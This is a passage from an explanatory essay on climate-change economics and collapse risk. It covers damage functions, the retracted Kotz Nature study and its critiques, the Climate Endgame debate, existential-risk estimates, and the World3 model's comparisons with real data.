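The shape of the damage function matters a great deal at high temperatures. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* uses quadratic, exponential and sextic damage functions. A quadratic function depends on the square of warming, and a sextic one includes its sixth power. The paper sets aside uncertainty about how temperature responds to emissions, because damage and the cost of cutting emissions explain much more of the variation in 2100 consumption.

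Suppose two economists agree that 3 °C would cost 3% of output, but one uses the square of warming and the other the sixth power:

| Warming | Loss, square | Loss, sixth power |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 °C | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 3.0 °C | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 3.3 °C (median for High) | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| 4.0 °C | 5.3% | 17% |
| 4.6 °C (median for SSP5-8.5) | 7.1% | 39% |

Both formulas give small losses at today's warming, so past data provide little basis for choosing between them. Replacing SSP5-8.5 with the High pathway halves the first economist's estimate and cuts the second's by almost 90%. The most alarming estimates of economic loss therefore often depend most on the retired pathways.

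Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, objects that a squared formula makes damage smooth and gradual. The criticism is fair, since a real economy may cope with rising heat for years and then suddenly lose a harvest or an insurance market. But a steeper curve doesn't fix this because it is also smooth, and a frightening result isn't evidence that the curve is right.

Modelers must also choose how long the damage lasts. If a hot year cuts output by 1% and the economy then recovers fully, 25 hot years in a row leave it 1% smaller than it would have been. If each loss is permanent, the same 25 years leave it 22% smaller. Damage can also reduce income indirectly, by reducing investment. *Investment incentive reduced by climate damages can be restored by optimal policy* models this and attributes 60% of the income lost without climate policy to direct damage, 21% to a poorer economy having less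 to invest, and 19% to investors expecting lower returns.

### Lower than it would have been, or lower than today

Economic losses in these studies are almost always measured against a hypothetical world without climate damage. Suppose output is 100 today and, without that damage, would grow by 2% a year to reach 167 after 26 years. A 19% loss would reduce the 167 to 136, leaving people poorer than they would otherwise have been but still a good deal richer than now. A reader who sees "income to fall 19%" will probably think it means a fall from today's 100 to 81.

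Over longer periods, the result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If output is 100 today and grows 2% a year, it would reach 442 after 75 years, and even a 62% loss would leave 168. At 1% growth, the same loss would leave 80, which is lower than today. A poor, hot country with slow growth and above-average damage could end up poorer than it is now while the world as a whole gets richer.

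### The Kotz study

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature* in April 2024. Its main results were losses of 19% and 62%. The institute's press release, *38 trillion dollars in damages each year* (2024), said the world economy was "already committed" to losing 19% of its income by 2050, even if emissions fell drastically at once. It put the damage at six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. A 19% loss worth $38 trillion a year implies a world economy of about $200 trillion a year before the damage.

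The team used 40 years of economic data from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how changes in temperature, rainfall and extreme weather affected each region's growth, including effects that appeared up to ten years later. Their results for high and low emissions were indistinguishable until 2049, which is why they called the loss a commitment. The 19% therefore doesn't depend on RCP8.5, although their estimate of 62% for 2100 with high emissions does.

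Other organisations quickly adopted the results. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, built them into its scenarios for testing banks. The new damage function quadrupled the projected impact of physical climate risk by 2050 in some scenarios (NGFS 2025). *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) describes the world economy as "on track to an income reduction of 11–29% by 2050". According to *4Ps framework*, a paper for health professionals, the world economy "will suffer" a loss of $38 trillion a year. Both losses are relative to a world without climate damage, which neither passage mentions.

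#### One country's data

In August 2025 Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, one of Carleton's co-authors, published a critique in *Nature*. They found that much of the result depended on a single country, Uzbekistan. Excluding it reduced the projected loss from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100, according to The Times of Central Asia. The lower figures were in line with earlier research.

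The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the fault to the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999, which came from a United Nations source that adjusts income for local prices. Someone had converted them into local currency at the market exchange rate, which made the country look much richer than it was. The figures from 2000 onwards came from the national statistics agency and were sound, so Uzbekistan's economy seemed to shrink by almost 90% in one year, as the Daily Herald reported.

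One country could matter so much because such models are usually fitted by least squares, which weights each error by its square. If growth differs from the model's prediction by three percentage points in a typical region and by 90 in an Uzbek region, the Uzbek region counts 900 times as much. The fitting then adjusts the estimated effects of weather to help explain a crash that never happened.

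#### Too many regions, too little information

The second critique was about uncertainty. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, pointed out that the team had treated regions of the same country as largely independent, even though a recession or a change of government affects Bavaria and Saxony alike. Schötz, who works partly at the Potsdam Institute himself, found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country in the part of growth that the model didn't explain.

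A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n regions have an average correlation of r, they carry as much information about their average as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent regions. The data had about 20 regions per country, so with r at 0.65 the answer is 1.5. The effect on a climate estimate also depends on how similar the regions' weather is, but a dataset that seemed 20 times as large as a national one held much less extra information than that.

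When Schötz corrected for the correlation, the results were no longer statistically significant. Mean annual temperature, the most important variable in the original study, no longer had a detectable effect, and the difference between high and low emissions was no longer detectable before 2100.

#### Retraction and reanalysis

*Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In the notice, quoted by Retraction Watch (2025), the team acknowledged that the changes were "too substantial for a correction". The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepted full responsibility for the error and announced that the team would submit a new version for peer review.

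The team had already posted a revised analysis in August. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, added a control for long-term economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The revised estimate of the loss by mid-century was 17%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%.

The small change in the central figure is less reassuring than it looks because the team changed the data and the model together, so the 17% doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the data. However, they report that leaving out Uzbekistan now makes less difference and gives a result within the main range.

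Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his criticism. The team defended the 500 km limit by arguing that correlations fade with distance. Schötz has the better argument on this point. In his analysis of the original model, regions of the same country more than 1,000 km apart had an average correlation of 0.66, as high as for close neighbours. A test that pools all distant pairs could easily miss this, because the correlation is close to zero for distant regions in different countries.

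None of this shows that warming does no economic harm. A statistically insignificant result is compatible with large damage as well as with none. Results also depend on which countries are included. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) finds a significant effect of temperature when it uses all the countries in one database, but not when it uses only those in a smaller database. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* complains that people have used the retraction to discredit the whole field. The complaint is justified, since the critics who found the fault still got a loss of 23% by 2100 from the same model, which would be enormous. NGFS sensibly told users about the retraction and reminded them that its scenarios are not forecasts.

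### An economy that never feels the heat

Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the emission pathways leave out the economic damage that impact studies calculate. This inconsistency is negligible when losses are small but serious when they are large.

If the loss of output grew steadily from zero today to the retracted figure of 62% in 2100, and emissions fell in proportion to output, total emissions for the rest of the century would be at least 31% lower. Under SSP5-8.5, that is a reduction of about 2,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would avoid roughly 1 °C of warming by the IPCC's central estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Losses that large would therefore prevent part of the warming that was supposed to cause them. By the same calculation, a 3% loss in 2100 would reduce warming by only about 0.05 °C.

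Emissions might not fall in proportion, because a poorer world could keep its old coal plants running for longer. The mismatch can also lead to underestimates of harm. Carleton and colleagues' estimate falls from 221 deaths per 100,000 to 73 partly because incomes grow and people can afford better protection from heat. If climate damage held back that growth, more people would die at the same temperature. A very high estimate of economic loss may therefore contradict a low estimate of deaths based on the same pathway.

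### More harm per degree

Researchers have also revised their estimates of how much harm each degree of warming does, so lower emissions don't make every older impact estimate too high. The IPCC's 2023 synthesis report concludes with high confidence that many climate risks are higher at any given level of warming than the IPCC judged in its fifth assessment.

According to *Climate tipping points – too risky to bet against* (2019), by Timothy Lenton and colleagues, the IPCC thought around 2000 that large abrupt changes, such as the loss of an ice sheet, were likely only if warming exceeded 5 °C. Its special reports of 2018 and 2019 suggested that the world could pass some of these thresholds between 1 and 2 °C. But these risk ratings are expert judgements on a scale that runs up to "very high", so researchers can't use them to calculate by what percentage to raise an estimate of deaths.

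Some economic estimates have risen too. The 2023 version of DICE puts the loss at 3 °C of warming at 3.1% of output, about 50% more than the 2016 version. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a November 2026 working paper by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, finds that the usual method misses part of the damage because it applies the same warming to every day of the year. Allowing for differences between seasons lowers projected annual growth in mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points, which adds about 16% to the damage. The Potsdam Institute's *Rising emissions have locked-in future climate impacts* (2026) presents a review in which more than 70 scientists also conclude that the costs are higher than previously understood.

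The two changes partly offset each other, and DICE gives a rough idea of how much. If damage rises with the square of warming, going from 4.6 °C under SSP5-8.5 to 3.3 °C under the High scenario cuts the damage estimate by 49%. Raising the damage per degree by half, as DICE did, brings the estimate back to about three-quarters of the original. By this calculation, an old loss estimate for the highest pathway is still too high for the new one, but by much less than the fall in emissions suggests. An old estimate for 3 °C of warming is too low by about a third, whatever the pathway.

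## Whether climate change could cause societal collapse, and how likely

The usual estimates of deaths and lost output assume that governments, trade and food supplies keep working. *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, is the best-known paper on whether warming could stop them from working. It argues that climate change could plausibly lead to a global catastrophe and that researchers have neglected the possibility. It proposes a research programme and an IPCC special report on the subject, but doesn't estimate how likely collapse is. *Reply to Kelman* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes *Climate Endgame* as a perspective piece that gives reasons for such research, not a full survey of it.

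### The case made in *Climate Endgame*

Kemp and colleagues begin with the heavy tail of climate sensitivity, meaning that sensitivity is more likely to be far above the best estimate than far below it. They cite an 18% chance that it exceeds 4.5 °C. That looks too high, because the IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, with about a 5% chance of more than 5 °C, and a lognormal curve through those two points gives roughly a 10% chance of more than 4.5 °C.

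Kemp and colleagues' most extreme example is the breakup of low cloud decks over subtropical oceans, which added about 8 °C of warming in one set of simulations with very high carbon dioxide concentrations. They write that the world could approach such concentrations by 2100. The threshold in the simulations was about 1,200 parts per million, almost three times today's 425 or so, and only the retired 8.5 pathways came near it. Every 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that stays in the air raises the concentration by about one part per million, so the 3,820 billion tonnes in the High scenario would raise it to about 915 even if land and sea absorbed nothing. Reaching 1,200 this century would need an enormous extra release from permafrost or some other natural store.

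Most of the argument doesn't depend on such temperatures, though. Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for concern, and the first is precedent. Climate change contributed to the collapse of earlier societies and to all five major mass extinctions. For thousands of years, people have also lived most densely where the average annual temperature is around 13 °C, so a rapid shift in climate could overwhelm their ability to adapt.

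Warming could also set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. Kemp and colleagues imagine great powers fighting over who may still emit carbon, or over attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They also mapped extreme heat projected for around 2070 alongside state fragility scores from 2021, and marked the capitals of nuclear-armed countries and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. The overlap between extreme heat and fragile states is striking, but it shows where heat would meet weak government only if the same states are still weak around 2070.

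Climate change could also cause collapse through cascading failure, in which trouble in one system spreads to others, as it did in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Such a cascade could start with food. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that, for the four biggest maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Whether people starved would depend on grain stocks, prices and whether exporting countries banned sales, none of which a crop model can predict.

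The last reason is that a hotter climate could make it harder to recover from another disaster. A country might cope with the heat in peacetime, when it can import food and repair its power stations, but be unable to rebuild in the same heat after a nuclear war. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk.

All four routes are plausible and worth studying, but nobody has measured how strong any of them is, so they aren't yet a reason to think that collapse is likely.

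Kemp and colleagues mislabel a scenario in a way that makes their case look stronger than it is. They write that the hottest quarter of model results for the "middle-of-the-road" scenario, SSP3-7.0, is substantially hotter than the coolest quarter for SSP5-8.5. But "middle of the road" is the name of the SSP2 storyline. SSP3-7.0 was the second-highest pathway of its generation, and elsewhere in the paper they correctly call it medium-high. The wrong name makes the comparison seem to show that a moderate path could easily produce worst-case heat, when it compares two high paths. The IPCC's very likely ranges for warming by the end of the century are 2.1 to 3.5 °C for SSP2-4.5, the actual middle-of-the-road scenario, and 3.3 to 5.7 °C for SSP5-8.5, an overlap of only 0.2 °C.

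### Whether researchers neglect warming of 3 °C or more

The claim that high warming is under-studied rests largely on two text-mining studies that Kemp co-wrote. *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) counted every temperature written in the form "X °C" in the IPCC's reports from 2013 to 2019. It compared each temperature's share of the mentions with its probability at a given carbon dioxide concentration. At 700 parts per million, warming of 3 °C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but made up just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more had a 10% probability but made up under 1%.

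A follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), covered all the IPCC's reports up to April 2022. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2 °C about equally often. In the sixth, only 14% of the mentions were of temperatures above 2 °C.

Counting how often reports mention each temperature misses some of their coverage of high warming. A chart of crop yields labelled "RCP8.5, 2081–2100" describes a world more than 4 °C warmer but doesn't count as a mention of 4 °C. The count for 1.5 °C also rises every time a sentence repeats the Paris Agreement's goal. In an online discussion of *Betting on the best case*, a critic posted IPCC charts on sea level, food yields, floods and fires to show that impact studies routinely use RCP8.5. The author who replied hadn't been aware that the impact literature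 mainly compares RCP8.5 with a low pathway, but argued that the study covered the IPCC's reports as a whole.

The count also includes temperatures that aren't levels of global warming. The IPCC's 2014 report on impacts mentions 8 °C three times, but one mention refers to local warming in the Arctic and another to the water temperature that suits salmon. Jehn and colleagues checked for such mismatches and found them especially common at high temperatures, so this particular error makes the gap look smaller than it is.

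Critics also objected that the probabilities came from a 2015 book, published before scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. With the sensitivities in Hausfather's model versions, the chance that 700 parts per million would eventually cause more than 6 °C of warming is still about 10%. But the chance of reaching 6 °C by 2100 is well below 0.1%, even under the High scenario, according to a lognormal curve fitted to Hausfather's results. So 6 °C is not neglected relative to its likelihood this century. 3 °C still is, since the odds of passing it by 2100 are about even under the Medium scenario.

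*Climate Endgame* gives one sentence to better evidence of neglect, a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health. The review found that 189 of them, or 9%, had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or of wider breakdown through famine, conflict or migration. A separate team, Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), also concluded in *The existential risk space of climate change* that researchers have poorly defined and analysed existential climate risk. Researchers seem to have done very little work on how a society might fail in a very hot climate, although they have studied such climates a great deal.

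Kemp and colleagues argue that collapse is understudied partly because climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In a 2026 working paper quoted in The Spectator Australia, Galiani and colleagues found that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers lean towards the more severe end of the underlying technical evidence, and that newspapers lean further the same way. The shift came mostly from emphasising the higher figures within a range, and hardly at all from choosing worst-case emissions scenarios. Scientists could still be avoiding the study of collapse, but if their summaries stress the more severe findings, it is hard to say they have a general habit of understatement.

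### The reply, and the answer to it

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, counted mentions of emissions scenarios instead of degrees of warming and got the opposite result. The extreme scenarios RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 made up roughly half of all scenario mentions in the impact volumes of the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments. They agreed that catastrophic outcomes deserve study but feared that more emphasis on extreme scenarios would crowd out research on likelier futures.

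They proposed SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high-end scenario and cited estimates that its warming would reduce world output in 2100 by about 2 to 15%. Even in SSP3, the storyline with the weakest growth, income per person more than doubles by then in most countries. Their conclusion that most of the world will probably keep getting richer is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about collapse, because the growth figures leave out the effects of warming and the damage estimates come from economies that were still functioning. SSP2-4.5 also doesn't look like a high-end scenario today. Its best estimate of warming is 2.7 °C, slightly below the 2.9 °C that Hausfather gives for current policies.

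Burgess and colleagues also warned that public fear can lead governments to adopt harmful policies. Forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s proved wrong, but they contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy, which, according to Burgess and colleagues, led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions. They added that Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, suddenly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in 2021, which helped bring on an agricultural and economic crisis.

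The population example is a serious one because the people who gave those warnings also thought they were being prudent. It is relevant to how to present a worst case and what powers to grant in response, but it doesn't make the worst case any less likely. The Sri Lankan ban had little to do with fear of climate collapse.

*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), by the *Climate Endgame* team, argued that their critics had confused catastrophic outcomes with high warming. A fragile society could collapse under moderate warming, while a robust one might survive much more. The reply listed five factors in the risk: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If these were independent and each had a 99% chance of not leading to catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be about 5%.

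The 5% is calculated correctly, since 0.99 multiplied by itself five times is 0.951. But the 99% is invented, and 99.9% would give 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that any one of the five factors is enough to cause a catastrophe. High emissions would kill a quarter of humanity only if the climate responded, the impacts were severe and societies failed to cope. If a catastrophe needed all five to go wrong, each with an independent 1% chance, its probability would be one in ten billion. The truth must lie somewhere between, because the factors influence one another. For example, a bad harvest makes a weak state weaker. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that the factors aren't independent, and they offered the 5% only as an illustration, so it shouldn't be quoted as an estimate.

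On coercion, Kemp and colleagues pointed to research on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. They argued that this research strengthened popular and diplomatic efforts to disarm in the 1980s and did not help dictators. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen since 1986, three years after the idea became widely known. But relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were also improving then, and they offer no evidence that separates the two causes. The example shows that a frightening scientific scenario need not lead to repression. Together with the population scare, it suggests that the political effect depends on what people propose to do about the threat.

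Their point about moderate warming is the stronger one, and Steel and colleagues make it more concrete. They argue that low-lying atolls could become uninhabitable above about 2 °C, as waves flood them more often and salt water spoils the wells. They think a "broken world" of widespread but not global collapse is no longer far-fetched above 3 °C, with heat and drought threatening large parts of the tropics. They treat 4 °C as a rough threshold for worrying about global collapse.

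Steel and colleagues call the risk of global collapse this century "non-negligible" because 4 °C falls inside the IPCC's "very likely" range for both SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5. They say "very likely" means 66 to 100%, but the IPCC uses it for 90 to 100%. More importantly, a temperature can fall inside a very likely range without being very likely itself. The range for SSP3-7.0 is 2.8 to 4.6 °C, and 4 °C is well above its best estimate of 3.6 °C. Across all plausible emissions, the chance of 4 °C by 2100 is probably between 3 and 6%. That still supports calling the risk of reaching 4 °C "non-negligible", but it isn't an estimate of the chance of collapse.

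### What past collapses can tell us

Archaeologists have linked droughts to the end of several ancient states. *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* (Peñuelas and Nogué, 2023) describes the Hittites, whose empire in what is now Turkey fell more than 3,000 years ago. Researchers studied the rings of old juniper trees and the carbon in the wood. Trees short of water grow thin rings and close the pores in their leaves, which raises the share of the heavier isotope carbon-13 in the wood. The junipers showed several very dry years in a row around the time the empire collapsed.

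The Maya, whose cities held up to 100,000 people, had cleared forests and lost soil before their political order broke down. Peñuelas and Nogué list similar processes in the Roman Empire, Norse Greenland and Easter Island, and conclude that collapse rarely has a single cause. Climate usually acted alongside war, bad government or overuse of land.

None of these collapses was global. A drought that began around 4,200 years ago may have contributed to the fall of both the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia and the Old Kingdom in Egypt, which suggests that one change in climate can strain several societies at once. But people elsewhere carried on, and so did many of the survivors. After the fall of Mayapan, the largest Maya city of its time, a network of small Maya states lasted until the Spanish conquest. The fall of a capital and its dynasty may count as a collapse in the political sense that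 Kemp and colleagues use, but most of the farmers around it may have kept feeding themselves.

Selection bias is also a problem. Scholars who study a collapse look for a drought, but few people write about the droughts that a kingdom survived. As an invented example, suppose that 15 out of 20 known collapses followed a severe drought, but that there were 300 severe droughts in the same period. Only 5% of the droughts would then have led to collapse. Nobody has a complete count for the ancient world. Peñuelas and Nogué do mention some successes, such as reservoirs in Sri Lanka that have supplied farmers for 2,000 years.

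Even a complete count would be hard to apply to the present. An ancient city with a failed harvest could rarely bring in grain from another continent, and its rulers had no weather forecasts or plant breeders. But its people mostly knew how to grow food, whereas a modern city depends on electricity, fuel and lorries arriving every day. Kemp and colleagues, who urge care with premodern cases, note that global trade cushions local shocks but can also spread them, especially if everyone relies on a few big suppliers.

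The size and direction of the change also differ. Humans have lived through ice ages and the warming that ended the last one, which is some evidence of resilience. But in a 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the Oxford philosopher pointed out that those swings were between today's temperature and colder ones. Nobody has experience of a world 3 or 4 °C hotter. History supports the claim that climate can help to bring down a vulnerable state, but we can't calculate a rate of global collapse from it because global collapse has never happened.

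### The numbers people have given

In his book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 1,000, the same as for nuclear war, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). An existential catastrophe is a permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a collapse that killed two billion people would not qualify if humanity eventually recovered.

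Ord reached this figure by reading the research and making a judgement. In the interview he said he knew of no effect of warming that could plausibly cause extinction or an irrevocable collapse. Even at 10 °C, he expected coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet to remain habitable. He worried about what he couldn't rule out. Frozen deposits of methane under the sea hold about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and although scientists expect any release to be very slow, he found no firm limit on it. He also worried about a "moist greenhouse", in which water vapour might add about 40 °C. Hot periods in the distant past reassured him only partly, because the continents were arranged differently then and today's warming may be faster.

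Ord has since become less worried. In *The Precipice Revisited*, written almost four years after *The Precipice* came out, he explains that emissions are heading for a lower path and that the IPCC has narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. Both changes make extreme warming less likely and so reduce the existential risk from climate change, but he gives no new figure for it.

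John Halstead, who wrote a report on climate change as part of the research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gave much lower estimates in 2022. He built several simple models of extinction from the direct effects of warming and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the risk of existential catastrophe from indirect effects, mainly a war between great powers, was also around 1 in 100,000, and he found it hard to get above 1 in 1,000.

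Halstead's and Ord's estimates are far apart, in large part because they disagree about how far to trust the evidence on runaway warming. Halstead argues that runaway warming would take at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than the recoverable coal, oil and gas could produce. He also notes that the Earth has been as much as 17 °C hotter than now without losing all its life. Ord knew of similar evidence but gave it less weight. Both believe that climate change will very probably not end humanity and that most of the remaining risk comes from things nobody understands well.

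In *Climate change problem profile*, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, guessed that climate change's contribution to other existential risks, such as war and pandemics, is no more than roughly 1 in 1,000. This estimate covers only indirect effects.

Forecasting tournaments are a more systematic method, though the largest one didn't ask about climate change as a cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes this tournament, held from June to October 2022 between specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants estimated the chances of human extinction and of a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and debated each other's reasons. The questions on particular causes covered nuclear weapons, diseases and artificial intelligence.

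| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from climate change | Next 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead | Extinction from direct effects of warming | All time | Below about 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe from indirect effects | Not limited to a century | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Climate change's contribution to other existential risks | Not stated | At most about 1 in 1,000 |
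| Superforecasters, median | More than 10% of humanity dead, any cause | By 2100 | 9% |
| Specialists, median | More than 10% of humanity dead, any cause | By 2100 | 20% |
| Superforecasters, median | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | 1% |
| Specialists, median | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | 6% |

The tournament's totals only put an upper limit on participants' estimates for climate change. Someone who gives a 9% chance to a catastrophe from any cause can't consistently give more than 9% to one caused by climate change, but could give far less.

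### Why no scenario produces these numbers

Because climate scenarios leave out the damage from warming, they can't supply a probability of collapse. Estimating one takes the same kind of sum as the overall chance of 4 °C:

P(collapse) = Σ P(collapse | warming) × P(warming)

Researchers can roughly estimate the chance of each level of warming from climate models and emissions forecasts. They have no tested model for the chance of collapse at each level, and no past case of global collapse to draw on. Suppose there is a 5% chance of warming passing 4 °C, a 1% chance of global collapse if it does, and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. The total chance of collapse is then about 0.15%, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from warming below 4 °C, because that is much more likely. On these figures, Kemp and colleagues are right to care about moderate warming. But if the chance of collapse above 4 °C is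 20% instead of 1%, the total rises to 1.1%, and about 90% of it comes from warming above 4 °C. Climate data can't be used to determine which of these invented figures is closer to the truth.

Part of the disagreement is about method. Halstead followed particular routes, such as crop failure leading to civil war and then to war between states, and estimated each step. Critics of his report replied that this misses how several weaknesses can combine, and gave more weight to past collapses and to theories of how failures spread. Halstead's method makes the assumptions easy to check but leaves out routes nobody has thought of. The critics' broader approach allows for such surprises but has no obvious way to quantify them.

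Forecasts also depend on who is asked and how the questions are worded. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists dropped out, against a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

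In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Some of that difference may have come from the examples shown with the questions, and forecasters used to small probabilities are probably less easily swayed. Still, changing the form of a question can evidently move an untrained person's answer by far more than the roughly hundredfold gap between Ord's and Halstead's estimates. An estimate for 2100 also depends on politics at least as much as on the climate, and Kemp and colleagues point out that even superforecasters can't accurately predict political events more than a year ahead.

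## The World3 and HANDY models of societal collapse

World3 and HANDY are computer models that produce societal collapses. They are much simpler than climate scenarios, none of which can end in a collapse caused by warming. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built World3 for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller about whether the world economy could keep growing. HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics) followed in 2014 and has only four main equations. Neither model simulates the climate in any detail, but newspapers have presented both as scientific predictions that civilisation will end.

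### How World3 produces a collapse

The Club of Rome, an international group worried about global problems, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* from Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues. Their model treats the world as a single unit and runs from 1900 to 2100. Its five main variables are population, food production, industrial production, pollution and the stock of non-renewable resources such as metals and fossil fuels.

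Two feedback loops drive growth in World3. More people have more children, who become parents themselves 15 to 30 years later, and factories make the machines for more factories. Other loops slow growth, because industry uses up resources and pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives, but they act with a delay. Pollution may take decades to affect crops, so the economy can grow well past the level it can sustain before anyone notices the harm. Modellers call this overshoot. The decline that follows is deeper if farmland has meanwhile degraded faster than it can recover.

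The best-known run, the "standard run", keeps the relationships between the variables as they were between 1900 and 1970. Industry devotes 5% of its capital to extracting resources until nearly half of them are gone. After that, companies must mine poorer and less accessible deposits, and by the time a quarter of the resources remain, extraction takes 60% of the capital. Too little is left for farming, health care and replacing worn-out factories, so industrial output, food and finally population decline. In the 1972 version, this happens around the middle of the 21st century.

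Because resource use grows, a larger stock does not delay the collapse proportionally. A stock that would last 250 years at the present rate of use lasts only about 61 years if use grows by 4% a year. Twice the stock lasts 78 years, and ten times the stock lasts 118. Doubling the resources in World3 also lets pollution build up for longer, and pollution then causes the collapse.

The team revised the model in 1992 and 2004. Later studies mostly compare four runs, described here in their 2004 versions:

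| Run | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (BAU), the old standard run | Relationships as in the 20th century | Collapse from resource depletion |
| BAU2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology (CT) | BAU2 with exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse |
| Stabilized world (SW) | CT with smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off |

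Meadows and colleagues wrote in 1972 that the graphs of these runs show "behavioral tendencies", such as whether a variable levels off or overshoots and falls. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, quotes their statement that the graphs are "not exact predictions" for any particular year and are predictive "only in the most limited sense of the word".

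The world economy is still growing in 2000 in every run. Many critics nevertheless treated the book as a failed forecast, claiming it had predicted that resources would run out by 1990 or that a collapse would come by 2000. The UN Environment Programme repeated the second claim in 2002.

In 1973 the economist Robert Solow made the better objection that World3 has no prices, whereas in a real economy a scarce metal becomes expensive and its users look for substitutes. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, replies that real prices leave out much of the cost of pollution and depletion, and that governments subsidise fossil fuels. Solow's point is strong for metals but weaker for pollution, because polluters often pay nothing for the harm they do.

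Other critics found that small changes to some of World3's settings could change its results considerably. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) concludes that the model illustrated a set of ideas, but that its makers presented it as more scientific than that and their opponents attacked it as a prediction. Turner later reran the model with the critics' changes and still got overshoot and collapse. His result is evidence against the claim that the collapse depends on a few finely tuned numbers, but it doesn't show that the equations are right.

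### Comparisons with real data

Turner, then at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the 1972 runs. The standard run fitted best, with a typical error below 20% for every variable except the death rate. The close match for population was partly luck, because errors in the birth and death rates cancelled out. In updates in 2012 and 2014, he again found that the standard run fitted best. Turner argued that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would have spread to the others and spoiled the fit. He concluded that the match gave "considerable but not complete confirmation" of the model's overshoot and collapse.

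That gives the match too much weight. Data up to 2000 can test how World3 simulates growth but not how it simulates decline, because the parts of the model that cause a collapse had hardly come into play by then. Turner estimated that between 76 and 91% of non-renewable resources were left, so extraction would still have needed only a small share of capital. That range was also wide enough to include all three runs. Pollution had risen to between two and three times its 1970 level, which in World3 shortens lives by about 0.2%. Shortening them by 10% takes 40 times the 1970 level.

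Gaya Herrington, a researcher at the consulting firm KPMG, repeated the comparison with the 2004 version and more recent data. She used ten variables: population, birth rate, death rate, industrial output per person, food per person, services per person, non-renewable resources, pollution, human welfare and the ecological footprint, a measure of human demands on nature. Her first test looked at the latest year of data and allowed a gap of up to 20% in each variable's value and 50% in its recent rate of change. Her second test covered the whole period since 1990 where data allowed:

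error = √(average of (run − data)²) ÷ average of data

Here, too, the limit was 20%. Herrington then counted how often each run came closest to the data, with ties counting for every run involved. CT scored seven, BAU2 six, BAU four and SW three, while two variables gave no usable result. Her figures for the latest year show how little the runs had separated:

| Gap between run and data | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW |
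|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Food per person | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
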